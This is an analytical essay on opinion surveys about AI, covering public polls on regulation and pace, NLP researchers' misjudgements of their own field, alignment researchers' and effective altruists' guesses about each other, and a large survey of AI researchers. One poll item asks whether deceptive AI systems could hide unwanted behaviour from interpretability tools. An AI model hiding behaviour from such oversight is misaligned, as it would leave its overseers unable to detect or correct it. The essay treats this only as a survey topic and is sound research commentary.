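Second Raven interviewed people after they had answered, so some who already disliked AI may have mentioned society to justify themselves. Second Raven also recommends the kind of AI interview it used, which gives it an interest in showing that ordinary polls fall short. But random samples show a similar pattern. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, while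 30% of employed people worried that it would make their own job obsolete.

### Regulation and the pace of development

Support for regulation stays high under most question wordings. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough and 13% said it was doing enough. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the July Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, whose opt-in sample might have leaned towards AI, 68% still favoured slowing development until there were stronger safeguards.

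Views on speed are just as consistent. About two-thirds of the adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues thought AI was advancing too fast, and 2% thought it was too slow. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. When Quinnipiac gave people four options on pace in September, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

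The size of the majority for regulation changes when pollsters mention a possible downside. Napolitan News Service asked voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead in AI. Of those voters, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% weren't sure. People may also want rules without trusting the government to write them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

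The gap between the parties also depends on the question. It was 7 points on Pew's measure of concern (56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans) but 22 points in the Annenberg survey on whether the government had done too little. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Someone could therefore cite a sound poll to describe AI as either a partisan or a bipartisan issue.

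### Where existential risk ranks

The public's worries rank differently in polls than in the videos. Creative theft was the most common theme in the resisting videos, but in two Annenberg surveys in 2026 that asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas, people were more pessimistic about eight of them than about the creative arts. The largest share, 69%, expected a negative impact on privacy, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Data centres made up only 6% of the resisting content, yet 61% of adults opposed new ones in their area, up from 49% a few months earlier. Politicians who talk about jobs and data centres are raising concerns the public shares, even if those concerns may be less prominent on TikTok.

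Artists have a reason to post about art, and Free Systems found signs of an organised campaign among them, with shared hashtags and coordinated requests to remove AI content. A topic can therefore dominate the videos that resist AI because the people who care about it are good at making videos.

Annenberg's list had no item for human extinction. When Quinnipiac asked about it directly in September, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. That 73% is high, but people can be concerned about many things at once, and the question doesn't measure how likely they think the danger is. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

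AI also ranks low among political issues. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of American voters, 1% named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% put it in their top two, compared with 46% for the cost of living. Voters in the July Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll picked job loss (41%) and power use (30%) as AI's main dangers. A campaigner can truthfully cite the 73% and an opponent the 1%, because voters can care about a danger when a pollster mentions it without putting it ahead of the cost of living.

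The most direct comparison is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

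The study aimed to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, so ranking last doesn't mean that people dismiss the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI. Three messages are also not much evidence about a whole theme. One badly received message lowered the average for mental health, and differently worded warnings about extinction might have done better. But Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public against AI risks, including existential ones, so they had little reason to hope for this result.

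## Language researchers' guesses about their own field in 2022

People in AI debates also make claims about what "the field" believes, and these are hard to check because pollsters rarely survey researchers and almost never ask them about each other. An early exception was the NLP Community Metasurvey, which a team of researchers in natural language processing (NLP) ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. NLP is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and today's chatbots grew from it. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that respondents often misjudged their colleagues' views, in one case by 30 percentage points. Because more than four years have passed, readers can also see how the majority opinions of 2022 have held up.

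### How the survey worked

Michael and colleagues wanted the views of active researchers, whom they defined as people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. By their count, 6,323 people qualified. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this definition, about 5% of the target group, and the results cover only those 327.

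Respondents read 32 statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" for each. There was no neutral option, and the instructions told anyone with even a slight preference to pick a side. People could also call a question ill-posed, say they knew too little or decline to answer. The percentages exclude those answers.

After each group of statements, meta-questions asked what share of the target group would agree or weakly agree. Respondents picked one of five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. Michael and colleagues counted each band as its midpoint when they averaged the guesses, so "0–20%" became 10%. Small gaps between the average guess and actual agreement are hard to interpret because the bands alone can produce an error of up to ten points. If everyone had known that 58% agreed with a statement, everyone would have picked the middle band, and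 the average guess would have been 50%.

The idea of asking researchers to guess what their field believes came from philosophy. In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Surveys, which asked professional philosophers for their views on 30 questions and, in a separate metasurvey, for estimates of their colleagues' views. They suspected that the received wisdom in a field might rest on "what most people think most people think". *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 931 of 1,974 philosophers from 99 leading departments answered the main survey, but only 216 of them completed the metasurvey, which took more work.

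Their fuller analysis, *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014), puts the average individual error at 14.8 percentage points. Many errors ran in the same direction. The philosophers expected 68% of their colleagues to regard aesthetic value as subjective, but 46% did. They expected an even split on whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, but 71% of those who took a side thought so. They got the leading view wrong on four of the 30 questions.

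### What researchers thought and what they guessed

The table gives a selection of the NLP results, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess | Misperception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 points |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% | −29 points |
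| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | −19 points |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| Anonymous review is worth restricting the early release of papers | 63% | 51% | −12 points |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% | −6 points |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 points |
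| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% | +1 point |

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The statement about scaling was deliberately extreme, and agreeing with it meant believing that established techniques would be enough, given the resources that might exist this century. Explicit linguistic structure means representations of grammar or meaning that come from linguistic theory and that a model doesn't have to learn. Michael and colleagues left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the community should use.

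The 36% figure is the share of respondents who found a catastrophe plausible, a word that can mean anything from "possible" to "likely". Even among those who expected NLP to have a good effect on the world, 32% found such a catastrophe plausible. Other respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong a comparison and would have agreed with something milder. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many researchers expected a disaster, or how many were worried about serious harm.

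### How much cautious guessing explains

This survey shows strong signs of cautious guessing, or staying near 50% when unsure. Actual agreement with the 32 statements ranged from 17% to 89%, but the average guesses ranged only from 35% to 73%. Respondents underestimated support for all 11 statements that more than 65% agreed with, and overestimated it for all three that fewer than 35% agreed with. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that cautious guessing could account for many of the gaps they found between guessed and actual agreement.

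The scaling gap is the largest in the survey, but people with no idea would have guessed about 50% and been wrong by 33 points. The gap on linguistic structure is much smaller but is better evidence of a real misconception. Half of the respondents agreed with that statement, so people with no idea would have been right by luck. The average guess was 38%, and caution wouldn't move guesses away from 50%. Ignorance alone also wouldn't explain why respondents thought scaling was more popular than linguistic structure, by 47% to 38%, when actual agreement was 17% for scaling and 50% for linguistic structure.

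The accurate guesses about AGI deserve similar suspicion, because actual agreement was 57% or 58%, close to what cautious people would guess anyway. The guess about catastrophe is more impressive, because 36% is further from 50%.

An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. The average guess for the share of colleagues who wanted any regulation was only six points below the real figure of 41%, but 31% of respondents guessed that it was fewer than one in five.

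People who were sure of their guesses did no better. The 5% who called themselves "completely confident" were the least accurate, with an average error of 20.9 points, and the "slightly confident" were the most accurate, at 18.5 points. That was the only comparison in which Michael and colleagues found a significant difference, and the completely confident group had about 15 members. The safer reading is that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. (These errors are larger than the philosophers' 14.8 points, but the bands inflate them.)

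### The evidence on Twitter

Michael and colleagues suggest several times that public argument misled their respondents. They write that the popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected the field's views. They make a similar point about anonymous review, which ACL venues protected by restricting when authors could post or promote their papers. Researchers had argued fiercely about the policy on Twitter, and people may have overestimated how many of their colleagues opposed it.

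Most respondents had the chance to form impressions on Twitter. Of the 327, 18% routinely posted about NLP there, 58% followed the discussion without posting often, and 21% rarely or never used Twitter for this purpose. Thirty-seven percent had heard about the survey through Twitter.

None of this shows that Twitter caused the errors. Michael and colleagues knew how each person used Twitter and what each person had guessed, so they could have compared the 58 regular posters with the 69 who stayed off it, but they report no such test. If guesses about scaling had a standard deviation of 25 points, the two averages in such a test would have had to differ by about nine points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and even then the difference would have been only a correlation.

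Michael and colleagues name Twitter in explaining the anonymity result, but this result is also one of the easiest to explain without Twitter. The average guess was 51%, which is what people would say if they knew only that the policy was controversial.

Philosophers' guesses about their own field are another reason to doubt that online discourse caused these errors. In 2009, when far fewer academics argued on Twitter, philosophers underestimated support for the leading view on most of the 30 questions, by up to about 20 percentage points. Some misjudgement of this kind seems to be normal in an academic field.

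Twitter may still have contributed to the belief that scaling was popular. Most respondents used the site but few supported the extreme claim, so the claim's visible supporters may have been a small number of prolific researchers or people outside the target group, such as engineers at AI companies. A reader could then judge the mood of the site correctly but wrongly attribute it to NLP researchers in general. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

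Some members of a field are more visible than others outside Twitter too. Women were much more likely than men to think linguistic structure is necessary (65% against 42%), and respondents' average guess for the whole field was 38%, close to the men's figure. If men gave more of the talks and wrote more of the well-known papers, respondents could have formed their low estimate at conferences.

### Who answered

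The 327 respondents were self-selected, and the 5% who took part could differ from the other 95%. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey through the ACL's mailing list, posters at a conference, personal emails and Twitter, where other users retweeted the main announcement more than 100 times. They think Twitter is probably one of the largest sources of bias in the sample.

That bias could distort both the measured agreement and the guesses about it. Twitter users may hold different opinions from their colleagues, and if the site misleads people about the field, overrepresenting its users would make the field's guesses look less accurate than they are. Nobody knows what share of all NLP researchers used Twitter, so there is no way to correct for either effect.

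Academics made up 73% of the sample and industry researchers 22%. In the 2023 conference version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues concede that this mix could account for part of the scaling gap, because support for scaling is strongly associated with industry and respondents may have pictured more industry colleagues than took part.

By a rough calculation, the mix of employers probably explains only a small part of the 30-point gap between guessed and real support. Even if every respondent who agreed with the scaling statement worked in industry, about 17/22, or 77%, of the industry researchers would have agreed. Industry would then have to make up about 61% of the whole field for real support to reach the guessed 47%, and even more under any less extreme assumption.

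Geography matters more for some of the close results. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Overall, 51% of respondents agreed that language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense, including 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Reweighting the regions to match the ACL's membership would lower overall agreement to about 46%. The average guess of 49% was two points below the survey result but would be three points above the reweighted one.

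### What happened to the scaling question

Developers went on to scale up language models enormously, and the models became far more capable. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that more training data had already brought further gains, and that the best models used newer techniques, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Developers have since added others, including trial-and-error training on problems that need long chains of reasoning.

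This makes the 2022 statement hard to settle as worded. Scaling produced much of the progress, but developers also changed the "established existing techniques" of 2022 as they scaled them up, and the statement's deadline is the end of the century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on when AGI might arrive, reports that scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's errors shrink as developers add computing power and data, have held over several orders of magnitude. Arguably the central dispute among forecasters is still whether scaling today's architectures will be enough for AGI. Sceptics argue that the models don't understand cause and effect, and estimates suggest that developers will run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032. But AGI is a much higher bar than solving the practical problems of NLP.

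Some of the views that accompanied scepticism about scaling have fared worse. Half of the respondents expected that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. The leading models of 2026 handle language extremely well without grammatical representations supplied by linguists. Another 72% thought the field focused too much on scale, shortly before scale transformed it. (That one is partly a judgement about priorities, and a researcher could still defend it.)

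Someone who concluded from the argument on Twitter in 2022 that half of all NLP researchers believed in scaling would have been wrong, since only 17% did. But that person would probably have been better prepared for the next four years than someone who knew the true figure and took the views of the other 83% as a forecast.

The majority may have been a poor guide partly because people's answers reflected more than their predictions. People who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think that private companies had too much influence over it, with a correlation of 0.43, the strongest between any two statements on different topics. Few university groups could afford to train the largest models, so some academics had reasons to dislike scaling that were unrelated to whether it would work. Michael and colleagues suggest reading the answers as something between sincere belief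 and a signal of which camp a person belongs to.

They also mention a more ambitious way of using such data, the "surprisingly popular" rule, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017. When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many wrongly say yes and expect everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicted, and the rule picks it as the correct answer even if most people said yes.

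Applied to the survey, the rule picks the sceptics' side on scaling, because 83% disagreed with the statement and the average guess implied that only 53% would. It also picks the view that linguistic structure is necessary, which looks doubtful today. The rule works only if a minority already knows the answer, and in 2022 nobody knew how far scaling would go. It also assumes that people guess each other's views reasonably well. If online argument had made support for scaling look greater than it was, scepticism would have been "surprisingly popular" even if the sceptics had no special knowledge.

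### Later surveys

No later survey of NLP researchers appears to have repeated the 2022 questions that asked them to guess their colleagues' views, so it is unknown whether their guesses have become more accurate. The closest follow-up is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. In that survey, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 60% doubted that future systems using similar technology would be. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers.

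Højer and colleagues borrowed an idea from the metasurvey and asked researchers whether others in their field shared their notion of intelligence. About 45% thought that more of their peers would agree than disagree, 35% were unsure, and 20% thought they were in the minority. Yet more than 80% of respondents chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence. Respondents may therefore have underestimated how much they agreed on the basics, but they didn't estimate a percentage, so the gap between perceived and actual agreement can't be calculated.

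A repeat of the survey that again sampled people with two recent ACL papers would miss more of the field than it did in 2022, and it might well miss many of the researchers most interested in scaling. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks where active NLP researchers publish. The ACL's venues had about 80% of their papers until 2020 and 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%. Getting enough responses would also be difficult. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), itself a survey of 155 researchers, reports that recent surveys of the NLP community had between 135 and 327 respondents, with Michael and colleagues' survey the largest.

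Alignment researchers have since answered meta-questions too, as have several groups of experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which concerns computer systems capable of subjective experience. Each expert estimated the chance that such systems would exist by 2040 and guessed the median estimate in their own group. Specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% when the real median was 50%. Professional forecasters guessed 30% when it was 15%. Philosophers and social scientists came closer, guessing 33% when it was 35%. But four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, so the accurate groups may just have had a real median near a third.

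## Alignment researchers' guesses about each other

The 2022 survey covered a whole academic field, most of which had little to do with AI safety. In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, put similar questions to alignment researchers and effective altruists, two groups much closer to the debate. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and it counts AI risk among its main causes. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in May 2024, both groups misjudged their own members' views on important questions.

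### How the surveys worked

AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists online. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so both samples were self-selected. It gave $40 to charity for each researcher with a current grant, and for each effective altruist who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the community as a whole believes X". For example, an effective altruist would say whether effective altruism was a force for good in the world, and then whether the community believed it was. Asking for personal views first, as in the first Princeton survey, might have influenced the guesses.

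### Where the guesses went wrong

The main errors in researchers' guesses about each other are below. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a top moral priority. "Capabilities" means how powerful AI systems are.

| Group and topic | What respondents thought | What they guessed the community thought |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers: AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community expected it |
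| Alignment researchers: advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive | Leaned strongly towards disagreeing | The community agreed |
| Alignment researchers: significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful | The community was not very hopeful |
| Alignment researchers: the field should draw on more disciplines | More than 55% agreed | The community was lukewarm |
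| Effective altruists: how promising work on AI risk is (1 to 5) | Average of 3.84 | Average of 4.43 |
| Effective altruists: longtermist causes should be the main focus | About 25% agreed | More than 40% said the community agreed |

The gap on AI risk is 0.59 points, or about 15% of the scale's range. Assuming 250 answers to each question, AE Studio's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen guess was higher than a randomly chosen rating about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Effective altruists considered AI risk a somewhat promising cause, but they ranked global health, animal welfare and research on how to choose between causes above it. Yet they predicted that the community would put AI risk and other existential risks first.

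Some people in the field have long feared that alignment research speeds up AI development, because making a model easier to steer can also make it more useful. Respondents mostly rejected the idea that researchers should avoid any alignment work with a chance of advancing capabilities, though they thought their colleagues would accept it. AE Studio suspects that respondents thought capabilities research was already moving so fast that alignment work would add little. Two respondents complained that the questions were unclear. AE Studio also had a stake in the answer, since it said the mismatch was especially interesting for its own research agenda.

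The finding that researchers were more hopeful than their colleagues supposed also needs some care. The same people generally thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem before AGI, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. People can expect significant progress and still expect it to fall short. Respondents who thought their colleagues were gloomy may have been thinking about whether the problem would be solved in time.

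AE Studio describes these errors as similar to the false consensus effect, but what it measured is pluralistic ignorance.

### What "the community believes" means

Even someone who knows everyone's opinion may not know how to answer a question about what "the community as a whole" believes. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers somewhat disagree with a statement (scored 2) and 40 somewhat agree (scored 4), so the average is 2.8. A well-informed colleague could answer "somewhat disagree", because most researchers do, or "neutral" (scored 3), because that is closest to the average. If everyone gives the first answer, the average guess is 2 and the group appears to be off by 0.8 points, although nobody has made a mistake. AE Studio acknowledges this source of noise and suggests that a future survey ask people to predict the whole distribution of answers.

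This problem can't account for most of the gap on AI risk. The real average was 3.84 and the typical answer was 4 ("somewhat promising"), so a well-informed respondent would have answered 4 on either reading. The average guess was 4.43, so at least 0.43 of the 0.59-point gap must have some other cause. The AGI result is also hard to explain this way, because most researchers were on one side of the question and the guesses were on the other.

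AE Studio ranked a finding about intelligence among its most important. Asked which single quality makes a person most effective, effective altruists named high intelligence about 2.5 times as often when predicting the community's answer as when giving their own. This gap could arise without any error if intelligence was in fact the most common choice. Suppose that 30% of people choose intelligence and no other quality gets more than 25%. Everyone who knows this would correctly name intelligence as the community's favourite, so 100% would predict it and 30% would choose it. Work ethic and people skills would look underrated for the same reason.

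Cautious guessing matters less here than it did among language researchers, because the effective altruists' guess about AI risk was further from the middle of the scale than the actual views were. Caution could still explain the lukewarm guess about drawing on more disciplines.

### Who answered

Respondents guessed what their whole community believed, and AE Studio compared those guesses with the people who happened to fill in the form. The measured gap therefore has two parts:

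*guess − sample = (guess − community) + (community − sample)*

Only the first part is a misperception. The second depends on who took part, and readers of the report argued about that at length.

One LessWrong commenter gave up partway through the survey because it was long and many of its questions were uninteresting. The commenter expected other busy people to do the same, especially since AE Studio was a newcomer that few of them knew. The respondents were therefore probably more junior and less involved, the commenter argued, than readers would assume from the terms "alignment researcher" and "organisation leader". AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed more than 20 organisations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

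The list is weak evidence, since one employee is enough to put a company on it. The other evidence is mixed. Of the researchers, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and most were under 30. AE Studio's recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, was fairly open. When a commenter asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted, the company encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part. The donations also suggest that the sample had close ties to newcomers. Of the 93 researchers whose choices appear in the report, 63 gave their $40 to AI Safety Camp or MATS, two programmes that train people to enter the field.

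Similar doubts apply to the effective altruists. *Survey for EAs* (Cameron B, Judd R and Hodgeson, 2024) defined active involvement by the five-hour rule. One reader objected that this excluded a person who gave away all income above a fixed cap and volunteered for an animal charity. Berg, one of the organisers, agreed that the wording was poor and said the survey would still include such people. The report lists donations on behalf of 164 of about 250 respondents. The number of actively involved people could be higher, because the company stopped donating on 9 March and kept the form open.

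Another commenter expected support for work on AI risk to be higher among the people most involved in the movement. AE Studio compared respondents by their years in the movement and found no significant difference, but conceded that years might be a poor measure of involvement. Larger surveys of effective altruists have found that people who work for the movement's organisations, or directly on its causes, rank AI risk and pandemics above global poverty and animal welfare. Those surveys measured how much priority people thought each cause should get, not how promising they thought it was, but the results make it possible that AE Studio's respondents guessed the community's ranking correctly and were themselves unusual.

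### Funders and prominent posters

The causes that effective altruists expected to be popular also received the most money. AE Studio concludes that major funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than ordinary members did, and that members mistook the funders' priorities for the community's. This is plausible because grants determine which organisations exist, and those organisations hire staff, hold events and publish. Members who judge opinion by visible activity will therefore see a good deal of the funders' opinion.

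This would also help explain why alignment researchers accurately predicted how their colleagues ranked the main research directions. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and evaluations of AI systems came first. Practical methods for making current models behave well came next, followed by plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves, and then theoretical work. A comment from MATS reported much the same order among its mentors and applicants in 2024.

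Researchers may be able to guess how their colleagues rank research directions because they can see what those colleagues work on. People choose projects partly because they find them promising, so papers and job titles are fairly good evidence of what the field thinks is worth doing. Nobody has to publish a paper saying that AGI is more than five years away, so on that question researchers depend on what colleagues say, and those who expect AGI soon have more reason to write about it. Rankings are also easier to guess than levels of agreement in one respect, because overrating the popularity of every direction by half a point doesn't change the order. That may be a weaker explanation, since effective altruists also had to rank causes and got the order wrong, at least for this sample.

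The errors are consistent with the influence of prominent posters. Some well-known writers on LessWrong have argued that AGI could come soon, that capabilities work is incompatible with safety, and that the outlook is bleak. Respondents overestimated support for all three views. Some also wrote that the field depends too much on a few thought leaders, according to a summary that AE Studio produced with a language model.

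But the company published no comparison of heavy forum readers with other people, and one would have been difficult because it recruited nearly everyone in both samples from the forums. People who avoid LessWrong might have made the same mistakes after talking to colleagues at conferences or in the office. The survey also can't separate the effect of funding from that of online discussion, since a cause that attracts grants also attracts people who write about it.

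### AGI timelines since 2024

The AGI result dates from early 2024, when "within five years" meant by early 2029. Later surveys have produced very different dates. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Only 22% put the chance at 50% or more by 2030. The definition included physical work, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for jobs done on a computer.

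A survey that spring gave much later dates. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters. In April and May, the panel estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

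The two surveys used different definitions and different people, so they can't be combined into a trend. The February survey does make the 2024 error look a little less bad, because about a fifth of the leaders gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, close to the date that researchers in 2024 had wrongly attributed to their colleagues. As with scaling in 2022, the mistaken view of what the field believed may turn out to be a better forecast than what it actually believed. Nobody appears to have asked alignment researchers the paired questions again, so it is unclear whether they still misjudge each other about AGI.

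### Guesses about digital minds

In February and March 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds*, a study of computer systems capable of subjective experience, asked participants to guess their own group's median answer instead of what "the community" believed. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy. The wording removes most of the doubt about what the question means, and the payment gives people a reason to think about their answers.

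The 18 specialists in AI research and policy guessed that their group would put the probability of digital minds by 2040 at 32%, but the group's median answer was 50%. Researchers who specialised in digital minds guessed 42% for their own group, and the actual figure was 50.5%, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the AI specialists' gap (p = 0.01), and caution doesn't explain it, because a cautious guess of 50% would have been right. But the median of 18 answers can shift a lot if a few people change their minds, and 50% is a natural answer for someone who is unsure.

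*Futures with Digital Minds* lists several possible reasons for the underestimates. Participants may have believed that they had special insight or that their colleagues were too conservative. Professional pressure may have kept people from admitting that they expected digital minds soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it was. The study may also have attracted people with unusually short timelines, and participants may not have allowed for this. One participant did allow for it, and predicted higher answers from digital minds specialists because of who would choose to take part.

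Alignment researchers thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner than those colleagues actually did, whereas the AI specialists in the 2024 survey erred in the other direction, underestimating how likely their colleagues considered digital minds. Online discourse could explain both errors if people talk freely about AGI and keep quiet about conscious machines. But an explanation that can account for an error in either direction needs independent evidence, such as a count of who posts about each subject, and neither study collected any.

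### The 2026 polls on alignment controversies

In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (June 2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked EA Forum readers to vote on a series of disputed statements. They explained that people they had spoken to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. All three work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. A second round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, followed on 30 July.

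For the second round, 14 researchers privately answered 14 questions on an 11-point scale, from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). Forum readers then voted on the same questions and one more, casting 1,444 votes in all. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* compares the two groups' average answers.

The groups differed most on whether extra work on s-risks, risks of suffering on an enormous scale, mattered more than extra work on existential risks. The panel's average was +1.2 and the forum's was −1.2. They also differed on whether deceptive AI systems could hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. On the forum, 84% agreed, but the panel was almost evenly split, with an average of +0.4. Both groups rejected the claim that work on s-risks was on track, and only 3 of 73 forum voters agreed with it.

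The difference between the forum and the panel doesn't measure how far the forum misunderstands experts, because voters gave their own opinions and nobody guessed anyone else's. The panel was also a poor stand-in for the field. The commenter Howie Lempel counted about five of the 14 as mainly researchers on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two more as focused on suffering, and doubted that anyone would describe nearly half of core alignment researchers that way. CaML had listed the bias among its caveats and agreed that the warning belonged at the top. With 14 people and a standard deviation of 3.2, the panel's +1.2 would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points even if CaML had drawn the panel at random.

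Many commenters also disputed the wording. Vasco Grilo said of the second round that the same person could strongly agree or strongly disagree with a statement depending on how they defined its terms. Another voter reported changing an answer considerably after learning from the comments what the question meant. In the June round, one statement said that robust alignment requires work during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Brazilek explained that "disagree" covered both people who thought later training was enough and people who thought no current method would work. Some of the most optimistic and most pessimistic voters would therefore have chosen the same side, and the average can't show which group was larger.

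## Prominent voices and surveys of AI researchers

Most people outside the field learn what experts think about AI from the few who make the news, not from the forums where alignment researchers argue. In September 2026 one of these experts was Jacob Coxon, 27, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of pretraining work there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post from Coxon's thread on X that had drawn 24.1 million views. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that senior staff toned this down for the press but admitted their fear elsewhere.

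*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at over 10%.

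Coxon's post described what Coxon thought people at the leading companies believe, but many readers probably took it to describe AI researchers in general. Surveys of that much larger group show less alarm, though how much less depends on the question.

### A survey of 4,260 researchers

The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London. The team started from 43,325 AI papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors in June and July 2024. Of the people emailed, 7,595 began the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses after dropping people who hadn't ticked the consent box.

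Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who began the survey. 5.3% finished it, and they analysed the answers of 4.3%. About three-quarters of the sample worked at universities or research organisations. Some were scientists in other fields who use AI, or social scientists who study it.

When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% of these researchers said the benefits were greater or the two balanced, and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's statistics office, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups agreed more about harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of the list.

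O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand, and 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as much more "normal" than public representations suggest, and they blame the mismatch on a few powerful voices who dominate the debate. The word "normal" comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control rather than a potential superintelligence.

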